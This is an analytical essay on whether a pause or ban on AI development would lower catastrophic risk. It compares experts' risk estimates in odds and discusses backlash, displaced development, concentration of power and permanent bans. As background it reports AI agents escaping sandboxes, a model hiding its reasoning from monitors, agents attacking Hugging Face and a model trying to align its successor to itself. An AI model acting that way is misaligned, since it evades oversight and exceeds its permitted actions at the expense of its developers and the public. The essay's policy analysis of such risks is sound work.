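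Evidence from later models partly supports her argument. Researchers could not have learned much from GPT-4 about agents that break out of sandboxes or shorten their reasoning when they know a monitor is present, because it was too weak to do such things well. But the same discoveries undermine her claim that alignment was keeping up. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and three years later its developer was struggling to contain its successors.

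Her historical comparison also fits a ban in late 2026 poorly. Researchers before 2020 had no capable models to study, but those working under a new freeze would still have Astra, Claude and many others, and could still learn a lot from them. For example, OpenAI has yet to explain why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning or why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at respecting limits, although it already has both models. Supporters of a pause also expect easy discoveries in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, because the field is young and has explored little.

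The August study offers some direct evidence, from one case, that researchers can make real progress on safety without a more capable model to study. One of its subjects was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024 that was far behind the frontier by the time the agents started work. The agents still closed most of its deception gap, and the method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

The agents that did the research ran on Opus 4.8, and GPT-4 almost certainly could not have conducted two days of experiments with so little help. A freeze in 2023 would therefore have left researchers with much weaker assistants than a freeze in 2026. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate to which Belrose contributed, makes a related case for a "surgical" pause, which developers would hold off on until they had advanced models to experiment on.

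Even so, researchers studying frozen models would eventually find few new surprises. A method that worked on every existing system could fail on the next one, as OpenAI's earlier finding about chains of thought did. Researchers might therefore learn more from several shorter pauses, each followed by a modest advance and new tests, than from a single long one, provided no single advance was large enough to be fatal.

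### When a ban closes the laboratories

A freeze on capability would leave the strongest existing models available for study, but a ban that closed the companies' laboratories could take them away. Much of the recent evidence depended on access that only the companies had. Sonnet 5 could practise on an early version of Opus 4.8 because Anthropic had kept one. OpenAI could test Astra at different points in its training, so it noticed that the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. Apollo, by contrast, could read Astra's chain of thought on only two of its three days, and it could not read Sol's at all, so it used GPT-5.5 for comparison.

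None of this work required building a model more capable than those that already existed. The August study's repairs also needed little computing power for training. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a 30-minute training run uses about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's proposed treaty would begin to monitor training. Together, 1,601 such runs would reach about 12 percent of that threshold. A ban based on computing power could therefore allow thousands of these experiments, while a ban on "training AI" would outlaw them all.

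The agents themselves would be harder to keep. They need a frontier model running in a large data centre, with permission to write code and use tools, which are the activities an alarmed government would be most likely to stop. OpenAI's emergency pause in September covered evaluations and tool use as well as training. Losing the agents for 11 days hardly matters, but losing them for three years could waste most of a ban, because in Gan's model a pause does little or nothing to reduce the risk unless researchers learn from it.

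An exemption for safety research would help, but lawmakers would struggle to define it. Belrose described alignment and capability as "almost inseparable", since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful. She expected governments to require approval for each safety project in case it advanced capability, and thought this would slow the field much as drug regulation slows medical research. If approval took six months, half of a one-year ban would pass before the first new project began.

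A simpler rule would permit any experiment on an existing model below a fixed limit on computing power, and let approved researchers keep using frontier models under supervision. It would still allow some work that improved capability, but safety researchers could start on the first day of the ban with the models and colleagues they already had.

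## What experts estimate a delay would be worth

Safety researchers would presumably make some progress during a ban if they kept their models and colleagues, and a few people who study AI risk have guessed how much that would reduce the risk. The simplest guess is that a year of delay, used well, would halve the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all the guesses assume that competent people would manage the delay and use it for safety work, so they are not estimates of what a panic-driven ban would achieve.

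### The published figures

In an online discussion of Anthropic's strategy, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a one-year pause could cut the risk from about 40 percent to 20 percent. He measured the pause by the resources that go into safety. Developers could either stop advancing for a year and put everything they have into safety, or devote half their computing power and researchers to it for two years, at around the time AI can automate all AI research. He compared this with a token effort, and assumed an organisation that takes the risk somewhat seriously and is moderately competent. He called the numbers "very low confidence".

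*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) covers a much wider range of delays. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives safety researchers about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company uses up its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it little support, and under Plan E, hardly anybody makes an effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Although Plan A is much safer, he thinks people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better.

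Gan built a model using the AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent, which come from an example of how a regulator might limit risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would cap it. The project says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is and offers the numbers only "for the sake of example".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave his own view in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies keep racing. He still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under his team's Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

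Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar claim without a percentage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

Matthew Barnett, a co-author of Mechanize's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, expects AI to do far more good than harm, so he compares delaying it to delaying a cure for cancer. He would oppose a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, a figure he offers as an illustration rather than an estimate. He would seriously consider supporting a pause if five years lowered the risk by 10 points, but he finds an effect that large implausible. Two people in the same discussion replied that they expect five years to lower the risk by about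 10 points or more.

The table compares these figures using odds, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Who and when | Delay or plan | Risk before | Risk after | Odds divided by | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, forum comment | One year devoted to safety | 40% | 20% | 2.7 | "Very low confidence" |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | About ten years with strong cooperation, against almost no effort | 75% | 7% | 40 | Estimates for the two extreme plans |
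| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Strict safety rules, with a year or so of delay at most | 75% | About 40% | 4.5 | An example |
| Kokotajlo on 80,000 Hours, July 2026 | A delay until 2040 | Over 50% | About 15% | 5.7 or more | Rough estimates of two different outcomes |
| Amodei, September 2026 | One or two years used for alignment | No figure | "Greatly" lower | Unknown | A direction only |
| Barnett, forum comment | Five years | No figure | 0.001 points lower | Depends on the starting risk | An illustration |

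Kokotajlo's row is the least reliable comparison, because losing control of AI is not necessarily a total catastrophe. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article from the Hungarian science news site Qubit, reports that members of his team put the chance of misaligned AI causing human extinction at 10 to 30 percent. Because the numbers measure different things, using that range as the "before" figure would make Plan A appear to do little good or even some harm, which nobody on the team believes.

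### Percentage points and odds

A risk of 40 percent corresponds to odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, which is 2.7 times the odds of 0.25 at a risk of 20 percent. A risk of 75 percent corresponds to odds of 3, which is 4.5 times the odds at 40 percent.

Percentage points alone can mislead because their meaning depends on the starting risk. A 20-point fall divides the odds by 6.3 if the risk starts at 95 percent, by 2.3 if it starts at 60 percent, and by about 26 if it starts at 21 percent. Barnett's 0.001 points would halve a risk of 0.002 percent but hardly change a risk of 40 percent.

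The next table applies the two smallest factors to people with different starting beliefs.

| Risk without a delay | Odds divided by 2.7 | Odds divided by 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 81% |
| 75% | 53% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 10% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

These figures are conversions, not predictions. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent because alignment might take decades would probably expect a year's delay to barely reduce the odds. A government also can't judge from the change in odds alone whether a delay is worthwhile. It needs to know how many percentage points the risk would fall, because the expected number of deaths depends on the probability itself. At a starting risk of 2 percent, even a delay that more than halved the odds would prevent a catastrophe in only about one case in 80.

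Greenblatt's figures also suggest that later years of delay are worth less than the first. The drop from 40 percent to 20 in the first year divides the odds by 2.7. The drop from 20 percent to the 7 percent of his Plan A divides them by another 3.3 but takes roughly nine more years, an average factor of about 1.14 a year. This comparison is rough because he gave the numbers on separate occasions, but it fits Carlsmith's expectation that researchers would make the easiest improvements early.

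### What each figure takes for granted

Greenblatt's Plan A and Plan E differ in much more than time. Under Plan A, governments would already have accepted that the danger was serious, and companies would be spending heavily on safety. Nobody can say how much of the fall from 75 percent to 7 percent comes from the ten years and how much from the political will that secured them. If a panic somehow produced a ten-year ban in a world that was otherwise like Plan E, the 7 percent figure would not apply.

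The AI Futures Project's example has a similar problem, because some of the fall from 75 percent to 40 would come from better decisions and might happen without any delay. Under the example's rules, a company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would have reason to withdraw that model, choose safer designs that cost more to run, and give a named person the authority to shut a system down. The project warns that a poorly run version of these rules could crowd out cruder ones that companies would find harder to evade.

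Plan A of *AI 2040* requires even more. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Kokotajlo's 15 percent estimate therefore applies to a decade in which one of the two main governments acts almost perfectly. *AI 2040* gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

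Greenblatt asks only for moderate competence, but people in the same discussion doubted that Anthropic would show it. One participant would bet that the company's leaders lack the philosophical skill to judge whether a remedy had removed a dangerous tendency or only hidden it. Another commenter pointed out that the employees who assess the company's models own shares in it, and that a pause of months or years could ruin the company. A legal ban would remove part of the temptation to declare models safe, because a company that has to stop anyway gains less from doing so. But officials would have to make the same judgement before lifting the ban.

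The value of a delay also depends on security. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as worrying that somebody might well steal a very powerful system if the company that built it held it back. The delay could then leave a more careful company level with a less careful one.

Suppose a panic-driven ban gained one effective year, but researchers could do only a quarter of the safety work that Greenblatt has in mind because laboratories were closed and approvals were slow. If the benefit shrank in proportion on a logarithmic scale, the ban would divide the odds by 1.28 instead of 2.7. The risk would fall from 40 percent to about 34 percent, a drop of 6 points instead of 20. The quarter and the proportional scaling are both invented, but most of the benefit in the original estimate depends on how people use the year.

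### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because he considered the models of that time too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. On this view, a year's delay would be worth a great deal now, though it would have been worth very little in 2023.

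He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the pace, the delay of a year or two would have to begin almost immediately.

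Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he is not asking for a ban. He proposes that companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and a limit on the pace of development, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that the right choices can make the risks very small.

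The follow-up also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effective delay from each.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
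|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and for the longer period Lifland makes the generous assumption that it covers every improvement to a model, however small. He also estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. (He suspects the model slightly understates this.)

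None of these measures would cause a delay close to the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. If each month of delay were as useful as a month of Greenblatt's well-run pause, two months would lower a 40 percent risk to about 36 percent. A waiting period would probably lower it less, since it does not require companies to spend the time on safety.

Critics also doubt that one or two years would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes the delay would probably have to be international. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China.

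Kokotajlo says alignment will probably take more than a year and is not sure that a decade would be enough. He points out that a misaligned system might hide its faults, that developers may have to stop and redo a training run several times on the way to superintelligence, and that safer methods may be slower. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve alignment in a few years, but human researchers alone probably could not do it in ten.

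In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is even more critical of small delays. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He argues that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is has to stop.

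That comparison assumes a slower driver learns nothing about where the edge is. Amodei believes researchers can see further ahead with each month they spend studying current models. OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some support to both men, because developers found and corrected several faults while the model's reasoning became harder to monitor.

Even people who favour delay disagree about when to start. Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that governments should slow AI aggressively once companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They all support a moderate trial, but some think an aggressive slowdown now would clearly be good, while others expect it to be neutral or only slightly good.

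### If a delay only postpones the catastrophe

A delay could have some value even if it left the risk unchanged. One rough online calculation assumes a 10 percent chance that AGI causes extinction and a population of ten billion. Postponing AGI by a day then gives people a billion extra days of life on average. At about 50 cents per day of life, roughly what it costs to extend lives through GiveWell's recommended charities, this comes to $500 million.

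The price is misleading, as someone pointed out in reply to the calculation, because it reflects how cheaply those charities can work, not what a day of life is worth. A larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the people who would die during the delay. If AI had a 90 percent chance of being safe and would have given each of the roughly 170,000 people who die every day another 20 years, a day's delay would lose about 1.1 billion days of life, roughly canceling the gain. If AI would have given them centuries, the loss would be far larger.

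If a delay does nothing to reduce the risk, its value for people now alive depends mostly on how much medicine a safe superintelligence would bring. This calculation leaves out everyone born later. One reply to Barnett cited Bostrom's much older argument that, if future people are given full weight, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Barnett doubts that anyone should take such a figure literally, because people can predict so little about the distant future.

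### How much trust the numbers deserve

In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Christiano recently led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now runs the Alignment Research Center. He hopes a slower path would be much safer, but gives no estimate for it. He says any figure is subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of past cases to count.

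The opinions in the first table also come from few people, and four of the six rows come from one group of collaborators. The *ai 2040 plan a thread* names Greenblatt as a co-author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, alongside Kokotajlo and Lifland. The group's members have read each other's arguments and share assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself. If one of those assumptions is wrong, all four rows could be wrong in the same direction.

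Even these collaborators differ considerably. Greenblatt's 7 percent and Kokotajlo's 15 percent both apply to about a decade of international cooperation, although the plans and outcomes are not identical. Converted to odds, the two figures differ by a factor of 2.3, which is almost as large as the effect Greenblatt expects from a one-year pause.

Nobody can check these estimates against past results, because no one has yet built a superintelligence. Some of the forecasters have a record on other questions. Astral Codex Ten praises Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" about AI between 2021 and 2025, though the blog's author also contributed to his scenarios. Christiano is mostly happy with his old predictions, but says AI has moved much faster than he expected. Forecasters who are good at predicting AI capabilities may not be good at predicting how much progress safety researchers would make in a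 year.

Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies, to answer two questions by show of hands. According to Qubit, he asked how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead.

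If Greenblatt's factor is spread evenly over the year, that one month of voluntary delay would lower the risk from 40 percent to about 38. But the audience was not asked how much the month would reduce the risk, and it was not a random sample of the field. Many of its members worked for the companies in question, so their answers are better evidence of what companies would do than of what the time would be worth.

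A survey on the value of delay would need each respondent to estimate the risk with and without a delay of a stated length. It would also have to specify who imposed the delay and what researchers could do during it. A respondent might give very different estimates for a year of funded safety research and a year in which police had closed the laboratories.

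## How a badly designed ban could worsen the outcome

A ban could raise the chance of catastrophe or cause some other permanent loss, although most experts who put figures on a delay assume that it lowers the risk or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He gives no probabilities, and some of them could hardly happen together. For example, a ban that everybody evades won't also end AI development permanently.

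### Development by less careful people

A company that can't train its next model in one country has a reason to train it in another, and a government that wants the model may help. Bostrom warns that work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or continue in secret. He also sees a danger in exempting national security work from a ban, as a frightened legislature might well do. AI development would then shift from civilian companies to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment.

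An international ban without inspections could also drive work into secret state projects. Carlsmith gives the example of the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years because the convention banning such weapons had no effective way to check compliance. A secret AI project might not need many chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years.

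The harm depends on how much more dangerous the new developer is. In Carlsmith's illustrative game between two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. Suppose the safer country has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and a one-sided ban cuts that to 50 percent. The overall risk rises from 52 percent to 55 percent. If the ban also gained a year that lowered the risk by 5 points whoever finished first, it would still help slightly. But if the rival's risk were 80 percent, the same ban would add 9 points, more than the extra year would remove.

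Developers who take over the work are not necessarily more careless than the ones they replace, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading company. Newcomers would also struggle to start quickly, because the most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A coalition that included those suppliers' governments could keep new projects short of hardware.

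Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit one version of this objection. If only democracies restrain themselves, authoritarian governments might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. But racing ahead is also risky. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rival states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. The paper suggests that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A verified halt might help to show this, but a civilian ban with a military exemption would probably alarm rivals further.

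### False alarms and backlash

Bostrom warns that if governments impose a ban too early, the public may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to support a pause when one would be useful. Badly drafted rules could add to public resentment by slowing useful products without reducing the real danger. AI companies might respond to a campaign for a ban by playing down the risks and sidelining safety researchers. Some campaigners might turn violent, which would make compromise harder.

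In Bostrom's scenario with AGI five years away, a backlash against an early ban could raise the risk. Suppose that without the ban, there is an even chance that developers pause for 1.3 years when AGI arrives. The average risk at launch is then about 29 percent. If the ban delays AGI by 1.3 years, but people come to see it as a false alarm and the chance of the later pause drops to 30 percent, the average risk rises to about 31 percent. In this example, the ban lowers the risk only if the chance of a later pause stays above about 39 percent.

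The result depends on Bostrom's assumption that safety research becomes far more productive once AGI exists. If early research were worth more, as in Gan's model, a ban could damage later support more and still lower the risk.

Nobody has good evidence about how strong the backlash would be. The 2023 open letter is relevant but weak evidence, since it never led to a pause. No catastrophe followed the letter, which Bostrom thinks could also discredit later warnings. Amodei still changed his mind about slowing down, so new evidence mattered more to him than the earlier false alarm, if it was one.

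A ban that took away people's jobs or savings could cause more lasting resentment than a letter did. Governments could limit the damage by presenting the ban as a precaution while investigators found out what had happened. If the investigators then concluded that it was safe to lift the ban, officials would not have to explain why a disaster they had predicted never came.

### Power over AI in fewer hands

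Whoever enforces a ban gains power over AI. Carlsmith is not very worried about this within a single country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and a national AI regulator could likewise examine a company's evidence that its next system is safe and then approve or refuse it. The regulator would not need to control any AI systems itself, and several companies could continue to compete.

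Rival countries would find this much harder to arrange. To approve an American system, an international body might need to see the secret methods behind it, and American officials would expect any Chinese staff to pass those methods on. China would have the same worry about American staff. The two governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose its rules on everybody else. In either case, very few people would control the most capable AI. This concentration of power is Carlsmith's most prominent worry about how restraint could do more harm than good.

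A ban on research would require even more intrusive enforcement. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is secretly developing better algorithms "extremely scary in itself". Limits on chips raise a milder version of the problem. Governments can control uranium tightly because it has only two main uses, weapons and electricity, and they don't have to watch the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and inspectors can't yet reliably identify dangerous uses without intruding on legitimate users.

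Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in 2023, guessed that a successful worldwide ban would carry a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny. She put the existential risk from misaligned AI at only 1 to 2 percent, so by her estimates the ban would be far more dangerous than misaligned AI. But her estimate for the ban covered arrangements ranging from an ordinary treaty with inspectors to a world government. Inspectors have monitored nuclear programmes for decades, and this has not led to a global dictatorship.

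Even a much smaller chance of tyranny could outweigh the benefit of a poorly run ban. Suppose permanent tyranny is as bad as catastrophe and a ban adds a 5 percent chance of it. Greenblatt's well-run year would still be clearly worthwhile, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40 percent to 20. The hurried ban in the earlier example lowered that risk by only 6 points, so the added chance of tyranny would cancel most of the gain.

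Power over AI is also becoming concentrated without a ban. Konwinski (2026) complains in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that scientists can do frontier research only if a handful of private companies let them. A delay could give legislators time to set up checks on those companies and on governments. Carlsmith accepts this argument but points out that the distribution of power could easily get worse during a pause, whereas researchers are unlikely to lose technical knowledge they already have. To limit the danger, he suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be transparent, and writing laws that expire unless governments renew them.

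### A ban that nobody lifts

In a 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom talked mostly about the dangers of AI and said people were still not worried enough about them. But he also saw a small chance that people would become too afraid and humanity would never build advanced AI at all, which he thought would be a tragedy. He had only added a second way for humanity to fail, though some listeners thought he had changed sides.

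*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains how a ban might become permanent. A government that adopts a moratorium for practical reasons is less likely to keep it too long than one responding to a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. By that reasoning, a panic-driven ban is especially likely to become permanent. Bostrom also describes how people could put off a launch indefinitely without ever deciding against it, like a swimmer who always wants another minute before getting into cold water. If the people in charge at any given time are neither very old nor very ill, they would prefer to wait, and so would their successors.

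If several countries could build superintelligence, competition would probably end this sort of procrastination. The danger is greater if one dominant government or an international body decides for everyone, because developers would have nowhere else to go. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that humanity will have that option, since any real ban will be too imperfect. But if he is right, the weakness that keeps a ban from becoming permanent would also let somebody break it before alignment is solved.

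A small chance of a permanent ban does not outweigh a substantial fall in risk. Suppose a hurried ban that eventually ends lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to 34, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 percent to 66. If the ban has a 5 percent chance of never ending, and a permanent ban counts as a total loss, the chance of a good outcome is still nearly 63 percent. In this example, the ban does more harm than good only if the chance that it never ends is above about 9 percent.

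Treating a permanent ban as a total loss is also harsh. People would lose the cures and extra centuries of life that Bostrom hopes for, but they would still live ordinary lives, and the ban, unlike extinction, could be reversed by a later generation.

### The case for acting while people are alarmed

A loose ban is more likely to push work to other developers, while a strict worldwide ban is more likely to concentrate power or last forever. Supporters of a hurried ban can therefore argue that governments should start with an imperfect one and correct it later, because they may not get another chance to impose one.

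Carlsmith considers a lack of political will the first and most important obstacle to restraint, but thinks this could change dramatically as AI affects people's lives more directly. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Governments can do extraordinary things when they believe the danger is real, but a frightening event may come well before anyone has finished planning. Grace also argues that the need for many people to coordinate is not a good reason to dismiss a slowdown. She has no strong view about which measures are worth taking, but thinks the first guess on whether to try slowing some AI research should be a strong "probably".

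Some advocates describe an early ban as a stopgap while countries negotiate stronger rules. Critics reply that the stronger rules may never arrive, and that the ban should then be judged on its own results. Even so, a hurried ban could leave behind things that a government could keep if it later wanted a better pause. To enforce the ban, officials would need a register of large data centres, staff who understood the equipment, and a legal definition of a forbidden training run. Courts would test that definition, and companies would get used to inspections.

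In Bostrom's scenario, an early ban's effect on the chance of a later pause could matter more than the time the ban gains directly. If an early ban raised the chance of the later 1.3-year pause from 50 percent to 70, the average risk at launch would fall from about 29 percent to 24. If it left that chance unchanged, the risk would fall by only about 2 percentage points. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban might do some good, since Bostrom thinks it could lead to more money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

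It is hard to say whether precedent or backlash would be stronger. The US pause on gain-of-function funding led to a permanent system of review, which is encouraging, but officials had planned a review of the risks from the start. A ban that only ordered a stop would leave a later government much less to use.

On balance, Carlsmith favours serious efforts to make restraint possible. He thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, and that people should work hardest on gaining the ability to slow down when safety requires it. But he does not think every available form of restraint would be worth having. He thinks that as people learn more, the drawbacks could outweigh the benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remained. He also thinks safety researchers should not give up technical work to campaign only for a ban, because the technical work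 could matter a great deal whether or not a ban happens.

That position is reasonable for someone who can choose among policies, but a public panic may leave only one available. The details of that policy would then matter a great deal.

### Two bans compared

The table compares two hypothetical bans on four features that largely determine whether a ban helps. In the first, an alarmed American government forbids the construction of new data centres for two years. In the second, the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a year and let inspectors check compliance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* briefly sketches an agreement like the second.

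| Feature | National data-centre moratorium | Verified US-China halt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Continues, but has to compete for scarce chips | Continues if the agreement reserves monitored chips for it |
| Chips and research | Limits new sites, but not existing chips or better methods | Stops large training runs, but may not stop work on better methods |
| Countries | One | The two leading ones |
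| Condition for resuming | A date, a vote or a court ruling | A date, or a safety standard both accept |

The moratorium would probably do little direct harm to safety research, because laboratories would keep their models and staff, and agents could still run experiments. But companies that felt they were in a race would protect capability research first, so safety teams might lose chips just when the public expected them to make progress. A rule that reserved a share of existing computing power for safety would make the moratorium much more useful.

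The moratorium's greatest weakness is that it restricts only buildings, and only in one country. Companies could move chips from serving customers to research, or build abroad. If the moratorium expired before research slowed much, Americans would have paid higher prices for very little delay, which would likely provoke a backlash. It would create little danger of tyranny, however, because officials would only have to refuse permits. It would probably not change the risk of catastrophe much unless the government used the two years to start registering chips and inspecting large training runs.

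The US-China halt has a much better chance of lowering the risk. Neither country would gain from the other's restraint, so less work would move to a more careless rival. Other countries could continue, but most would need time to catch up. The agreement would also require far less surveillance than a worldwide ban on research, and neither government would have to hand its AI systems to the other or to an international body.

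A ban that is easy to verify could also block safety research. Bostrom suggests that inspectors might verify that each side's largest AI centres are idle, which is fairly easy to check, but idle centres can't run the AI agents that do this research. Carlsmith regards research on real AI systems, including research by AIs, as the main purpose of a pause lasting a few years, so he would want the agreement to allow it. Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted research from forbidden training. The halt would be more productive, but each side might find it harder to trust that the other was complying.

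A halt that covered only training runs would also leave both countries free to improve their methods. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits on computing power as methods improve, which would avoid the need to monitor every researcher. That would probably be enough for a one-year halt. Over ten years, the limits might have to cover ordinary computers, and enforcing them would begin to require the kind of surveillance that makes a strict ban dangerous.

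Governments also have to decide what developers must show before they resume. A national regulator could require a safety case, meaning a detailed argument with evidence that the next system will not cause a catastrophe, and have neutral experts check it. Bostrom thinks a standard like this might be better than an outright ban in theory but difficult to write precisely enough in practice. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the experts would also need access to secrets that neither country wants to share. A fixed end date avoids that problem and makes a permanent ban less likely, but both countries could restart when it passed, even if nobody had learned how to make the next system safe.
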